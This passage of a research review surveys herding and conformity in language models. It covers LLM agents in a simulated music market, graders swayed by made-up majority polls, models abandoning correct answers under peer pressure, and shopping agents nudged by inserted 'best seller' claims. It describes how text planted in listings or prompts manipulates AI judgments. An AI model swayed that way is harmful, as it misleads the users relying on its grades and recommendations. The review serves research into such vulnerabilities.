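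The site randomly assigned each person to one of nine worlds. In the independent world, the menu showed only band and song names. In the other eight, it also showed how many earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world had the same songs and every count started at zero, so any large differences between the worlds' hits had to come from participants influencing each other.

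The researchers ran this experiment twice. The first menu was a grid of songs in random order, and the second was a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. According to Salganik and Watts (2009), participants who saw counts on the grid had about a 20 per cent chance of listening to the current favourite, compared with 7 per cent for a song of average popularity. In the ordered column, the figures were almost 50 per cent and about 5 per cent.

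Songs' success became more unequal when people could see the counts. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) gives the Gini coefficients, which are 0 if all songs are equally popular and close to 1 if one song gets every download. In the first experiment, the coefficient was 0.25 without counts and 0.35 with them. In the second, it was 0.20 without counts and 0.51 with them. Success also varied more from world to world when people could see the counts. The songs that did best in the independent world rarely did badly elsewhere, and the worst rarely did well, but Salganik and colleagues found that almost any other result was possible.

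### Whether the human herds corrected themselves

An early lead can fade. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) gives the example of an option that 15 per cent of people would choose over a better one if they saw no counts. By chance, 95 per cent of the first group choose it. If the next group gives equal weight to its own taste and to the count, 55 per cent of that group will choose it. If the two groups are the same size, the overall share falls to 75 per cent, so 45 per cent of the third group will choose it, and the lead keeps shrinking. The worse option stays ahead only if influence is so strong that each majority leads to an equal or larger majority in the next group.

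Van de Rijt tested whether the rankings in Music Lab had corrected themselves over time. He split the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half and compared each half's ranking of the songs with the ranking in the independent world. The correlation rose from the earlier half to the later in 15 of the 16 worlds with visible counts. The average rose from 0.63 to 0.78 in the first experiment and from 0.57 to 0.66 in the second. Random samples of downloads from the independent world gave correlations of 0.79 and 0.75 for the later half, so the later choices in the first experiment were almost as close to independent taste as they could be.

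Another Music Lab experiment, which van de Rijt reanalysed, was a stronger test. Partway through, the researchers reversed the counts, so the most popular song moved to the bottom of the list with the lowest count and the least popular moved to the top. Among later participants, the best song still beat the worst, by 75 downloads to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

It is less clear how far the correction would have gone. Salganik and Watts saw the differences between worlds level off and did not expect a longer experiment to change them much. They used total downloads, which include the early choices and so respond slowly when later participants choose differently. But Krumme and colleagues simulated the second experiment for 100,000 listens, about 40 times its real length, and the differences between worlds shrank by only about a third. In their model, a popular song keeps getting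 more listeners and therefore more downloads, even if people judge each song they hear on its merits.

### The same market for language models

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues used 48 new songs generated with the AI music tool Suno, so a model could not have read about the songs or their popularity during training. The agents saw titles and lyrics but heard no music.

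The researchers tested 13 models, with a separate population for each. Every agent had an invented age, gender, country and taste in music, and acted once, in two steps:

1. It read all 48 titles and picked exactly four.
2. It read the lyrics of those four songs and decided whether to recommend each one to others.

Each recommendation added one to the song's count before the next agent began.

Every model had 17 worlds. The independent world had 1,440 agents, who saw the titles in random order without counts. The other 16 worlds had 720 agents each, who saw the counts at both steps. In the eight weak-influence worlds, the order of the titles was still random. In the eight strong-influence worlds, the titles were in order of popularity, and the prompt included a sentence explaining this order. The total is 12,960 agents per model, or 168,480 for all 13 models.

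### Measuring divergence and unpredictability

Hashemi and colleagues measured each song's success by its share of all the recommendations in its world. Their first measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, shows how far the shares in an influence world are from those in the independent world:

divergence = sum over all songs of [share with counts × log(share with counts ÷ share without counts)]

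The measure is 0 if the shares are identical and grows as they become more different. The researchers first added half a recommendation to every song's total because the formula fails if a song has no recommendations in the independent world.

The second measure, unpredictability, is how much a song's share differs between the influence worlds. For each song, the researchers averaged the difference in its share across every pair of these worlds, then averaged the results over all songs. For a baseline, they repeatedly split the independent world into two random halves and compared the halves.

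Here is an example with three songs and two influence worlds:

| | Song A | Song B | Song C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent world | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Influence world 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Influence world 2 | 20% | 70% | 10% |

With natural logarithms and no added half-recommendations, the divergence of world 1 is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.20. For world 2 it is about 0.34, so the average is 0.27. The shares of songs A and B each differ by 60 percentage points between the two worlds, and song C's share is the same in both. Unpredictability is the average of these three differences, 0.40.

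If both worlds had ended up like world 1, the divergence would still be 0.20, but unpredictability would be 0. The counts would have made the favourite more popular in both worlds, and luck would not have decided the winner. High unpredictability is therefore better evidence than high divergence that a few early choices decided the outcome.

### How strongly the models herded

All 13 models diverged from their independent choices under both kinds of influence. On average, they diverged about nine times as far as people did under weak influence and four times as far under strong influence. Under weak influence, models that don't reason before answering diverged 2.4 times as far as those that do, and under strong influence they diverged 3.2 times as far. GPT-5 was close to the human level when the list was in order of popularity, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times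 as far as people did.

Unpredictability is easier to picture as the share of recommendations that would have to move to different songs for two typical worlds to match. In the three-song example, this share is 60 per cent. For the non-reasoning models under strong influence, the reported unpredictability of 0.0292 converts to about 70 per cent, compared with 7 per cent when the same models saw no counts. The reasoning models' average converts to about 37 per cent. For people in the second Music Lab experiment, the value that Krumme and colleagues give converts to about 30 per cent.

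Randomness in the models' answers doesn't explain the herding. When Hashemi and colleagues lowered the temperature of the eight non-reasoning models from 1.0 to 0.7, the average divergence under strong influence rose slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75.

List position complicates the comparison with people under strong influence. People tend to pick songs near the top of a list whatever its order, and under strong influence the popular songs are at the top. Most of the models picked fairly evenly from the whole list when its order was random. Some of the apparent herding among people may therefore have been a habit of starting at the top, in which case the models' response to popularity is more than four times the human one. But the counts might also have made the models pay more attention to the top of the list. The researchers suggest a test that puts the least popular songs first, so that following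 the crowd requires picking from the bottom.

### The first thirty agents

To see how much early choices mattered, the researchers correlated the songs' shares among the first 30 agents in a world with their shares among all later agents. They also correlated the final shares with those in the independent world. These are the results for people and four of the models:

| | Match with independent world, weak | Match with independent world, strong | Match with first 30, weak | Match with first 30, strong |
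|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Under strong influence, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted songs' later success better than results from the independent world did for every model. In Gemma 3 4B's worlds, later agents reproduced the early shares almost exactly, and the songs that Gemma's agents preferred without counts had little advantage. The first 30 agents can make at most 120 recommendations, or 2.5 per song on average, so a song's early lead is weak evidence that later agents will like it.

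The human figure of 0.32 is low partly because the sample was small. Salganik and colleagues report that the average participant in the first experiment downloaded about 1.2 songs, so the first 30 people would have made about 35 downloads. That is fewer downloads than songs, so the early shares are mostly noise and would predict later choices poorly even if people followed the counts as readily as the models did.

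The models' herds also did not reliably correct themselves. Hashemi and colleagues repeated van de Rijt's comparison of the earlier and later halves. The match with independent taste improved in some of the models' worlds and worsened in others, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. The reasoning models herded less, but they did not consistently correct themselves either. Each world ended after 720 agents, so a longer run might have produced a correction.

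Van de Rijt argues that herds should correct themselves when tastes are strong compared with social influence. The models did have strong tastes. Without counts, their recommendations had an average Gini coefficient of 0.45, compared with 0.19 for people, so each population already concentrated on a few favourites. Weak preferences are therefore unlikely to explain the lack of correction, at least for the average model. More likely, the models gave the counts too much weight.

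### More capable models herded less

The researchers compared each model's herding with its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science, general problem-solving and work as an agent. Higher-scoring models herded less. The rank correlation was −0.851 under strong influence (*p* < 0.001) and −0.551 under weak influence, a borderline result (*p* = 0.051). Scores also correlated negatively with unpredictability, measured relative to each model's own baseline, at about −0.7 under both kinds of influence.

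Part of this relationship may come from reasoning rather than general capability. The two are hard to separate because the five reasoning models averaged 32.0 on the index and the other eight averaged 11.4. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons, and DeepSeek-V3.1, which the researchers ran without reasoning, have similar scores of 19 and 21. Under strong influence, R1 diverged less than V3.1, and its results matched its independent choices about twice as well. But GPT-5 nano, which also reasons and scores 19, diverged at least as much as one of the non-reasoning models, while the other four reasoning models diverged less than all of them. With 13 models that also differ in size and training, the data can't show which of these features reduces herding.

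Hashemi and colleagues expect future models to be less susceptible to popularity signals on simple tasks like this one. They warn that models could become more susceptible on harder tasks, or when agents argue with each other and have incentives to conform.

### Differences from the human experiment

The factor of nine is a rough comparison, because nobody has run the agents' version of the experiment on people. Lyrics without music may give a reader less to judge a song by, and a less certain reader should rely more on others' choices. Music Lab's participants also downloaded songs for themselves, while the agents decided whether to recommend songs "to others". Earlier recommendations are evidence of what other people will like, so it makes sense to use them in the agents' task.

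Requiring every agent to pick four songs may have made herding more likely. Music Lab's participants listened to nearly four songs on average, but the median was one, so a minority must have listened to many more. Such listeners give unpopular songs a chance, and the agents' market had no listeners like them. When the researchers let agents pick 12 songs under strong influence, the average divergence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, though the differences between models remained. Similarly, when Salganik and Watts repeated the second experiment with an older group who listened to about twice as many songs, success seemed to become more predictable.

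All the agents in a world ran on the same model, so if that model tends to choose whatever is popular, every agent probably does too, despite its invented profile. In a mixed population, agents that ignore the counts could keep less popular songs in contention, as van de Rijt's example requires. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a company runs many copies of one model, but its results are less likely to apply to a market with many different models or with people in it.

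Whether a song deserves a recommendation also has no right answer, so choices that differ from the independent ones are not necessarily mistakes. A song with a dull title and excellent lyrics would do badly in the independent world because few agents would pick it. If some early agents happened to read and recommend it, visible counts could help others find it. Krumme and colleagues found that in Music Lab the songs people chose to play were not especially likely to be the ones they downloaded after listening. In their long simulation with visible counts, downloads per 100 listens rose from about 39 to 51 because more people found songs they liked. Hashemi and colleagues could test whether counts help agents find better songs by having agents judge all 48 sets of lyrics without counts and using those judgments as a second baseline.

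### Counts affect both reading and judging

A recommendation count can help a song by leading more agents to read its lyrics and by making those who read them more likely to recommend it.

The first effect, on how many agents pick a song, can grow much larger than the second, on the share of those readers who recommend it. Each agent picks four of the 48 songs, so in a world of 720 agents the average song has 60 readers. If half of them recommend it, it gets 30 recommendations. If a high count led half of all agents to pick the song, it would have 360 readers and get 180 recommendations at the same approval rate. If the count also raised the approval rate to 75 per cent, the total would be 270. In this example, the count multiplies the number of readers by six and the approval rate by only 1.5. The number of readers could grow at most twelvefold, while an approval rate that starts at 50 per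 cent can only double.

Following the recommendation count at the first step can be sensible, because a title such as "Moonlight Laundry" gives an agent little idea of whether the lyrics are good, and earlier agents had read the lyrics before recommending the song. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the songs' popularity in every recorded reasoning trace from the influence worlds.

Krumme and colleagues conclude that download counts in the human experiment influenced which songs people played but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. A simulation based on this assumption came close to the real inequality and unpredictability, so an effect on judgment isn't needed to explain them, though there may still have been one. Salganik and Watts report that in the second experiment, 40.1 per cent of listens led to a download when people saw counts, compared with 37.7 per cent when they didn't. The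 counts may have led people to better songs or made the same songs seem better.

Hashemi and colleagues write that songs with an early lead got both more readers and more favourable assessments. Their main measures combine choosing a song to read with assessing it, so they don't show how much of the herding came from each. In the experiment with false health videos, models had to judge every video they received, so popularity couldn't affect what they looked at. A model could therefore herd strongly in the music market by choosing popular songs to read, and still ignore view counts when it judges a health claim.

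Researchers could separate the two effects by showing counts beside only the titles in some worlds and beside only the lyrics in others. In the second group, they could also give agents four random songs to read, which would remove the choice of what to read and leave only the effect on judgment.

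## Judges and agents told what the majority thinks

The agents in the music market saw a number and had to work out what it meant. In many other experiments, the prompt states what most people or agents prefer. This is a stronger cue than a view count because it includes the answer the crowd favours, while a view count shows only that people watched something. Models often follow the stated majority, especially on questions they can't check themselves.

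### Graders given a made-up poll

Researchers often use one language model to grade the answers of others. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, tested whether a made-up poll could sway such a grader. They had 16 models answer 50 questions and compare the answers in pairs, labelled System Star and System Square. Each grader saw every pair in both orders and chose the more coherent answer. In the bandwagon test, the prompt also included a claim that 85 per cent of people believed one of the two systems was better.

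Ten of the 16 graders sided with the named system in more than 70 per cent of cases, compared with the 25 per cent that Koo and colleagues expected from random choices. The researchers then gave eight of the graders a sentence claiming that 0 per cent of people preferred the named system. A grader that followed the poll should now have avoided that system. In a separate test, the prompt contained an irrelevant remark about one system, such as that it liked to eat oranges and apples. The table shows how often each grader chose the system that the added sentence named:

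| Grader | "85% of people" | "0% of people" | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 86% | 0% | 6% |
| Cohere | 82% | 0% | 14% |
| WizardLM | 76% | 27% | 27% |
| Baize | 82% | 32% | 24% |
| Alpaca | 75% | 52% | 81% |
| InstructGPT | 85% | 56% | 54% |
| Vicuna | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ChatGPT's and Cohere's choices changed with the percentage, but Vicuna chose the named system about 80 per cent of the time whatever the sentence claimed. Koo and colleagues suggest that Vicuna was influenced by the phrase about people's beliefs and not by the percentage. The result for the irrelevant remark suggests a simpler explanation, that any mention of a system made Vicuna choose it. If the test had used only the 85 per cent version, ChatGPT and Vicuna would have seemed about equally swayed by popularity.

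GPT-4's score of 0 is harder to interpret because the description of the test fits two designs. The poll may have favoured the same answer in both orders. Without the poll, GPT-4 chose the same answer in both orders for about three quarters of the pairs, so if it had ignored the poll, it should still have agreed with it in well over a quarter of pairs. A score of 0 would then mean that GPT-4 avoided the popular answer. Alternatively, the poll may have always favoured the same label while the answers swapped labels, in which case a consistent grader that ignored the poll would score 0. The second design is more likely, because GPT-4 also scored 0 when the poll showed no support for the named system and when the prompt mentioned oranges.

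These results are dated, since all 16 graders are from 2024 or earlier. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) cites a later paper by Ye and colleagues, *Justice or Prejudice?*, in which majority votes also shifted model graders' verdicts. A grader that reasons through both answers before choosing may depend less on a poll. The reasoning models in the music market herded less than the others, but recommending songs is a different task from grading.

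### Swapping the majority

Malberg and colleagues' test for the bandwagon effect can also detect its reverse. The model reads about a management task and two opinions on how to handle it, one of which the majority supports. In a separate call, the opinions swap labels but the majority stays with the same label, so it now supports the other opinion.

Suppose a firm is opening a branch abroad, and one opinion favours hiring local staff while the other favours sending staff from headquarters. A model could respond in three ways:

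| | Majority favours hiring | Majority favours sending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges the opinions themselves | Hire | Hire | No effect |
| Model follows the majority | Hire | Send | Bandwagon effect |
| Model avoids the majority | Send | Hire | Reverse bandwagon effect |

Each prompt serves as the comparison for the other, so the design can tell these patterns apart without a no-cue baseline. But the majority's label must vary from test to test. Otherwise, a model that always picked opinion A would seem to follow a majority that always held A, or to avoid one that always held B.

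Malberg and colleagues scored each model from −1 to 1 over about 1,000 such tests. The 20 models, all from 2024 or earlier, averaged 0.33 and ranged from 0.01 for Mistral Small to 0.80 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. No model showed a reverse bandwagon effect (a negative score) on average, though some may have avoided the majority in particular cases.

Larger models often scored higher than smaller ones from the same developer. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.71 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.19, while GPT-4o scored 0.66 and GPT-4o mini 0.32. In the music market, by contrast, more capable models herded less. The task may explain the difference. When two opinions about a management problem are both reasonable, a capable model has little basis for choosing between them, so the majority's support is a fair reason to pick one.

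The same design would suit health videos. A researcher could attach 10 million views first to a claim and then to its opposite, and see whether the model's preference changed with the views.

### When a model gives up its own answer

Graders see a poll before they have formed a judgment, but in other experiments a model answers a question alone before seeing its peers' answers. Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, did this mainly with GPT-4o mini and measured the flip rate, the share of cases in which the model changed its answer. The multiple-choice questions came from three factual sets and three sets that they class as opinion.

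The first test had a single peer, whose answer the researchers chose using the probabilities the model gave to each option. When the peer agreed with the model, the flip rate was 0.03, so the model rarely changed its answer without disagreement from the peer. The rate was 0.48 when the peer gave the model's second choice, and still 0.29 when the peer gave the answer the model thought least likely.

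Cho and colleagues found that the model flipped most when it gave its own answer a low probability and the peer's answer a high one. They call the second probability "perceived confidence", but it measures how plausible the model already found the peer's answer, and the peer expressed no confidence. The flip rate for a second-choice answer was 0.58 on a set of very hard science questions and 0.09 on an easier set.

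Peers are less persuasive when they claim to be certain. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, when four peers all gave the same wrong answer, the models switched to it on 22.8 per cent of the questions they had first answered correctly. The figure fell to 18.6 per cent when the peers stated their answer with great certainty, and rose to 24.9 per cent when they gave a one-line reason. Certainty weakened the effect in at least 21 of the 23 models on every set of questions.

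### Numbers, names and reasons

Cho and colleagues also tested five ways of telling the model several peers' answers: the number of peers behind each answer, the percentage, a list of their names, each peer's answer in turn, and each answer with a reason. On factual questions, the flip rate was 0.21 or 0.22 in the first four formats and 0.30 with reasons. On opinion questions, it was between 0.27 and 0.30 in all five.

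The size of the majority mattered least when the prompt gave reasons. On factual questions, the correlation between flipping and the margin of agreement (peers who agreed with the model minus peers who disagreed) was −0.37 when the prompt gave percentages and −0.07 when it gave reasons. The extra flips are therefore doubtful evidence of a bandwagon effect, because a model that changes its answer in response to a good argument isn't just following the crowd. Percentages are a purer test of social proof, and with them the model did respond to how many peers were on each side.

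The model also changed its answer more readily when the prompt listed the peers who disagreed with it before those who agreed, although the information was the same.

In a final experiment, groups of five agents answered 500 difficult factual questions, and each agent then revised its answer after seeing the other four. Cho and colleagues counted a group as right only if all five agents ended on the correct answer. The last column below, which follows from their figures, shows how often a unanimous group was right:

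| | Unanimous | Unanimous and right | Share of unanimous groups that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No peers | 13% | 4% | 31% |
| No peers, step-by-step reasoning | 28% | 23% | 82% |
| Peers, random format | 56% | 18% | 32% |
| Peers, most persuasive format | 54% | 29% | 54% |
| Peers, least persuasive format | 69% | 16% | 23% |

Groups were unanimous four times as often when agents saw each other's answers, but their unanimous answers were no more reliable. The most persuasive format did better, probably because it included reasons. Agents that reasoned alone and happened to agree were right most often. This fits the theory of cascades, in which agreement is strong evidence only if people reached it independently.

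### Whether the sentence itself does the work

*The PIMMUR Principles* criticises five studies in detail, including *Herd Behavior*, and repeats them with a different design. It argues that a sentence such as "10 other agents chose B" involves no interaction, because one model is responding to a number the researcher wrote and the other agents exist only in the prompt. The sentence also resembles classic conformity experiments so closely that a model may recognise the test and produce the result it associates with that test. In about 84 per cent of the studies of conformity and peer influence that published enough detail to check, at least three of six recent models could identify the experiment from its instructions.

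The redesigned experiment replaced the summary sentence with a round-table discussion, in which the tested agent had to work out the others' opinions from what they said. Agents flipped their answers less often, and in some configurations the herd effect disappeared. Across 2,152 observations, the odds of a flip were 1.54 times as high with the summary sentence as with the discussion. For example, if 30 per cent of answers flipped with the summary sentence, about 22 per cent would flip after a discussion.

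*The PIMMUR Principles* concludes that the original herd behaviour was probably an artefact of the method. A factor of 1.54 supports a weaker conclusion, that the sentence exaggerated an effect that remained in many cases. The redesign also changed several things at once. An agent that has to gather opinions from a conversation may misjudge the majority or notice the arguments more than the numbers, and either would weaken the majority's effect even if the agent had never recognised the test. Recognising the test could also reduce conformity, because textbooks present conformity experiments as warnings and a model might resist the group to look independent.

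Fixed cues are easier to defend when the question is about models rather than human society. *The PIMMUR Principles* exempts studies of how a collection of machines behaves. It also allows an experimenter to show an anchor in a study of anchoring, as long as the prompt doesn't tell the model to pay attention to it. By the same reasoning, a researcher may show a model a view count to learn whether view counts affect it. The artificial part of Cho's design is also realistic for many systems, because a model that reads a product page or a social media post sees a bare number beside the content and can't question the people behind that number.

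### Whether peers mislead more than they help

Qu and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, then saw the answers of six simulated peers and answered again, with its first answer still in view. The researchers counted harmful revisions, from a right answer to a wrong one, separately from beneficial ones, from wrong to right.

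In a separate test, all six peers said they were unsure, and the models still changed 25.3 per cent of their answers. A good part of any flip rate may therefore come from asking the models to answer again rather than from peer influence.

When the six peers were divided, with three giving the right answer and the other three each choosing a different wrong one, the models gave up 15.6 per cent of their right answers. When all six gave the same wrong answer, the models gave up 62.9 per cent. The models corrected 32.7 per cent of their mistakes when the peers were divided and 51.5 per cent when all six were right. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct, since unanimous peers raised the share of right answers given up by 47.3 percentage points and the share of mistakes corrected by only 18.8.

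The choice of baseline accounts for part of that gap. When peers were divided, the right answer had three votes and no other answer had more than one. This comparison group already leaned towards the truth, which should have kept harmful revisions low and beneficial ones high, leaving harmful revisions more room to rise. Without the baseline, the gap shrinks to 62.9 against 51.5 per cent. The two figures also come from different questions, and Qu and colleagues note that the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder.

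The models varied widely around these averages. Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5 per cent of its right answers when the group was wrong and corrected 98.2 per cent of its wrong answers when the group was right, so it followed the group nearly every time. The corresponding figures for Gemma-2-9B were 18.4 and 5.0 per cent.

Hussain and Nielbo's larger models were easier to correct than to mislead. On MMLU, they corrected 59.6 per cent of their mistakes when the peers were right and abandoned about 25 per cent of their right answers when the peers were wrong. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the figures were 94.3 per cent and about 82 per cent. Neither experiment settles whether models in general are easier to mislead than to correct, but both show that a model with little knowledge of its own tends to accept the group's answer.

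Across the 23 models, those with higher accuracy on MMLU conformed less (a correlation of −0.64), while the number of active parameters made no difference. The models also conformed less in subjects where their average accuracy was higher, with a correlation of −0.92 across MMLU's 57 subjects. Some of the right answers were lucky guesses, made without the knowledge to support them. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked only at answers that the models had kept when a single peer disagreed, and four peers still overturned 14.7 per cent of them.

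*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) did find that conformity fell as models got larger, from 27.8 per cent in models of up to 4 billion parameters to 10.4 per cent in those of 7 to 14 billion and 7.1 per cent in those of 27 billion or more. Most of that drop occurs at sizes smaller than any Hussain and Nielbo tested, so the two results are compatible.

### Resisting wrong majorities and accepting right ones

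Telling a model to stand firm sometimes has no effect. When Cho and colleagues added the instruction "Please be stubborn", the flip rate on factual questions stayed at 0.55, the same as with "Please be agreeable". Other prompts make models firmer, but even when the group is right. Qu and colleagues asked each model to reflect on the whole conversation and revise its answer if necessary. Harmful revision under a unanimous wrong group fell from 63.9 to 41.2 per cent, but beneficial revision under a unanimous right group also fell, from 52.7 to 33.4 per cent. The models had mostly gone back to their first answers, whether or not those were correct.

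Hussain and Nielbo measured this trade-off for six remedies. They define resistance as the share of right answers that a model keeps against a unanimous wrong group, and receptivity as the share of wrong answers that it corrects after a unanimous right group. Four of the remedies illustrate the results:

- Devil's Advocate adds a dissenting peer with a different wrong answer.
- Reflection asks the model to reconsider.
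- Anchored Reconsideration asks it to decide on the merits, and to abandon its own answer only for a reason it can name.
- Reasoning-first has it work through the question step by step, with the peers' answers in view, before it answers.

These are the changes in percentage points compared with no remedy:

| | Resistance, MMLU | Receptivity, MMLU | Resistance, SimpleQA | Receptivity, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
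| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | +10.0 | −8.0 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 | +5.1 | −5.6 |
| Reasoning-first | +2.6 | +2.2 | +5.9 | −7.3 |

Whenever a remedy that required an immediate answer made the model more resistant to a wrong majority, it also made the model less receptive to a correct one. Plotted against each other, the two measures fell close to a single downward line. Anchored Reconsideration did no better than the rest, although Hussain and Nielbo had designed it to improve both. A confident wrong group and a confident right one look the same in the prompt, so an instruction about how much to trust the group applies to both. In signal detection terms, these prompts shift the model's response criterion, meaning how readily it follows the group, without improving its ability to tell right groups from wrong ones.

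Reflection's overall effect on accuracy depends on how often the group is wrong. On MMLU, for every 100 cases in which an agent is right and the group is wrong, Reflection preserves 7.9 right answers. For every 100 cases in which the agent is wrong and the group is right, it prevents 15.3 corrections. It therefore raises accuracy only if the first situation is more than about twice as common as the second. Among five independent agents that are each right 60 per cent of the time, the second is at least 3.4 times as common as the first, because the other four agents are much more likely to agree on the right answer than on the same wrong one. Reflection would make that group less accurate. It could help if the other agents were copies of one model that shared its mistakes, or if an attacker controlled them.

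### Where reasoning helps

Reasoning was the exception to the trade-off between resistance and receptivity, but only on some questions. Hussain and Nielbo divided MMLU into 20 subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, and 37 that depend on recall. Reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 on the first group, but had no detectable effect on either in the second. It also failed to raise both on the very hard science questions, where the models could rarely complete a correct derivation. The researchers divided the subjects this way after seeing the overall pattern, but a rater who knew nothing of the study sorted 56 of the 57 the same way.

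Qu and colleagues had less success with step-by-step reasoning. When the peers all gave the same wrong answer, it cut harmful revision from 63.9 to 36.5 per cent, but it also made the models less likely to correct their own mistakes. Their models were smaller and reasoned both before and after seeing the peers' answers. The first round of reasoning stayed in the conversation, where it could lead a model to keep a wrong answer. Models in Kumaran's experiment also tended to keep their first answer when it was visible to them.

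Judging a health claim is more like answering a recall question than a math question. A model can't derive the effect of celery juice on blood pressure from first principles, so asking it to reason may do little to keep it from following a stated majority. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up evidence would help where reasoning can't, but they haven't tested this.

### Breaking up a unanimous group

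A system's designer can also change how united the group appears. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, conformity on MMLU was 7.5 points lower when one peer in an otherwise wrong group gave the right answer. In Devil's Advocate, a dissenter who gave another wrong answer had no clear effect. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), which used moral dilemmas, one ally made four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen-3.7-Max, less likely to abandon their first choice.

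Smaller models may need more support than that. *LLMs Trust Their Own* gave each model seven peers and varied how many of them were allies. In the largest models, conformity fell with the first ally and kept falling as more were added. In models of up to 4 billion parameters, it barely changed with one or two allies and dropped to 3.5 per cent only when four of the seven peers were allies. These smaller models seem to follow whichever side has more peers.

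*One Axis, No Brake* (2026) reports that a unanimous wrong panel causes about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a mixed one. It also argues that no filter applied after a revision can keep the good changes and discard the bad, because sorting them requires the correct answer, and a model that already had it would not have needed its peers. It recommends avoiding the creation of a false consensus. A system creates one when it polls five copies of one model and reports that "all five agree."

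## Ratings and popularity claims in product recommendations

When a seller writes "our best-selling model" in a product description, a language model can't check the claim. It may still be sensible to give the claim some weight, because choosing a coffee machine isn't a matter of true or false in the way a health claim is, and what other buyers chose is often a fair guide to quality. It is hard to tell whether a language model is using popularity reasonably or responding only to the words.

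### Adding a popularity claim to a description

In *Bias Beware*, Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025) asked models for recommendations from a list of ten invented products, such as coffee machines, with prices, star ratings and descriptions. In one version, they added the sentence "This is the most popular choice among the customers!" to one product's description and changed nothing else. In another, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite that description to include the same claim and paraphrase the other nine so that the target product wouldn't stand out. They shuffled the products and repeated each test 100 times.

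The table shows how many percentage points more or less often each model recommended a coffee machine after the change:

| Model | Popularity sentence added | Rewritten as popular | Rewritten as nearly sold out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | +25.9 (8) | +14.7 (3) | −19.0 (5) |
| Llama 70B | +40.1 (9) | +18.8 (8) | −17.2 (6) |
| Llama 405B | +33.0 (10) | +20.3 (3) | −22.0 (6) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +25.3 (10) | +10.6 (5) | −13.5 (6) |
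| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +42.1 (8) | +9.8 (4) | none |
| Mistral Large 2 | +21.7 (6) | none | −15.0 (1) |

Each figure averages only the products whose rate changed significantly, so it overstates the typical effect. The number in brackets is how many of the ten products changed significantly. If the other seven products didn't change, Llama 405B's rise of 20.3 points would be about 6 points across all ten. The added sentence had a broader effect and also moved products up the list by 0.9 to 1.9 places on average.

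Wording that suggested scarcity usually made models recommend a product less, so the rewriting itself can't explain the gains from popularity. Products that the models had seldom recommended gained the most. The effects were smaller on real Amazon listings, whose longer descriptions often contain sales language already. Even so, the popularity claim raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's recommendation rates for three of the laptops from 12, 2 and 12 per cent to 30, 13 and 32 per cent.

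Reasoning didn't help with product recommendations, although reasoning models herded less in the music market. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mode on, the rewritten description raised the recommendation rate by 14.8 points for five products.

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the popularity claim offset a loss of about 0.27 stars. The coffee machines' ratings ran from 3.9 to 4.8, so this was almost a third of the gap between the lowest and the highest. The listings gave no review counts, so the claim was the only sign of how many people had bought a machine. If the seller were honest, it would be reasonable for a model to give the claim some weight.

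### Varying ratings, review counts and labels

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that showed eight products at a time. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels, then estimated the separate effect of each on what three models bought. Their estimates imply the following for a product that a model would otherwise choose 10 per cent of the time:

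| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 more stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The "Overall Pick" label is an endorsement by the shop, so it reflects popularity only indirectly. A low-stock label had no detectable effect on Claude or GPT-4.1 and made Gemini slightly less likely to choose the product.

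The models were less reliable when the only difference between listings was a slightly higher rating. When one listing was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7 per cent of trials and the older GPT-4o in 71.7 per cent. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), which had models choose between Amazon sellers, also found that models differed considerably in how they weighed ratings, customer feedback and price.

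In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on pairs of products in a simulated shop. Each model could open both product pages before putting one item in its cart. In some trials, the researchers added one of ten lines under a product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a claim that more than 50,000 customers had bought it.

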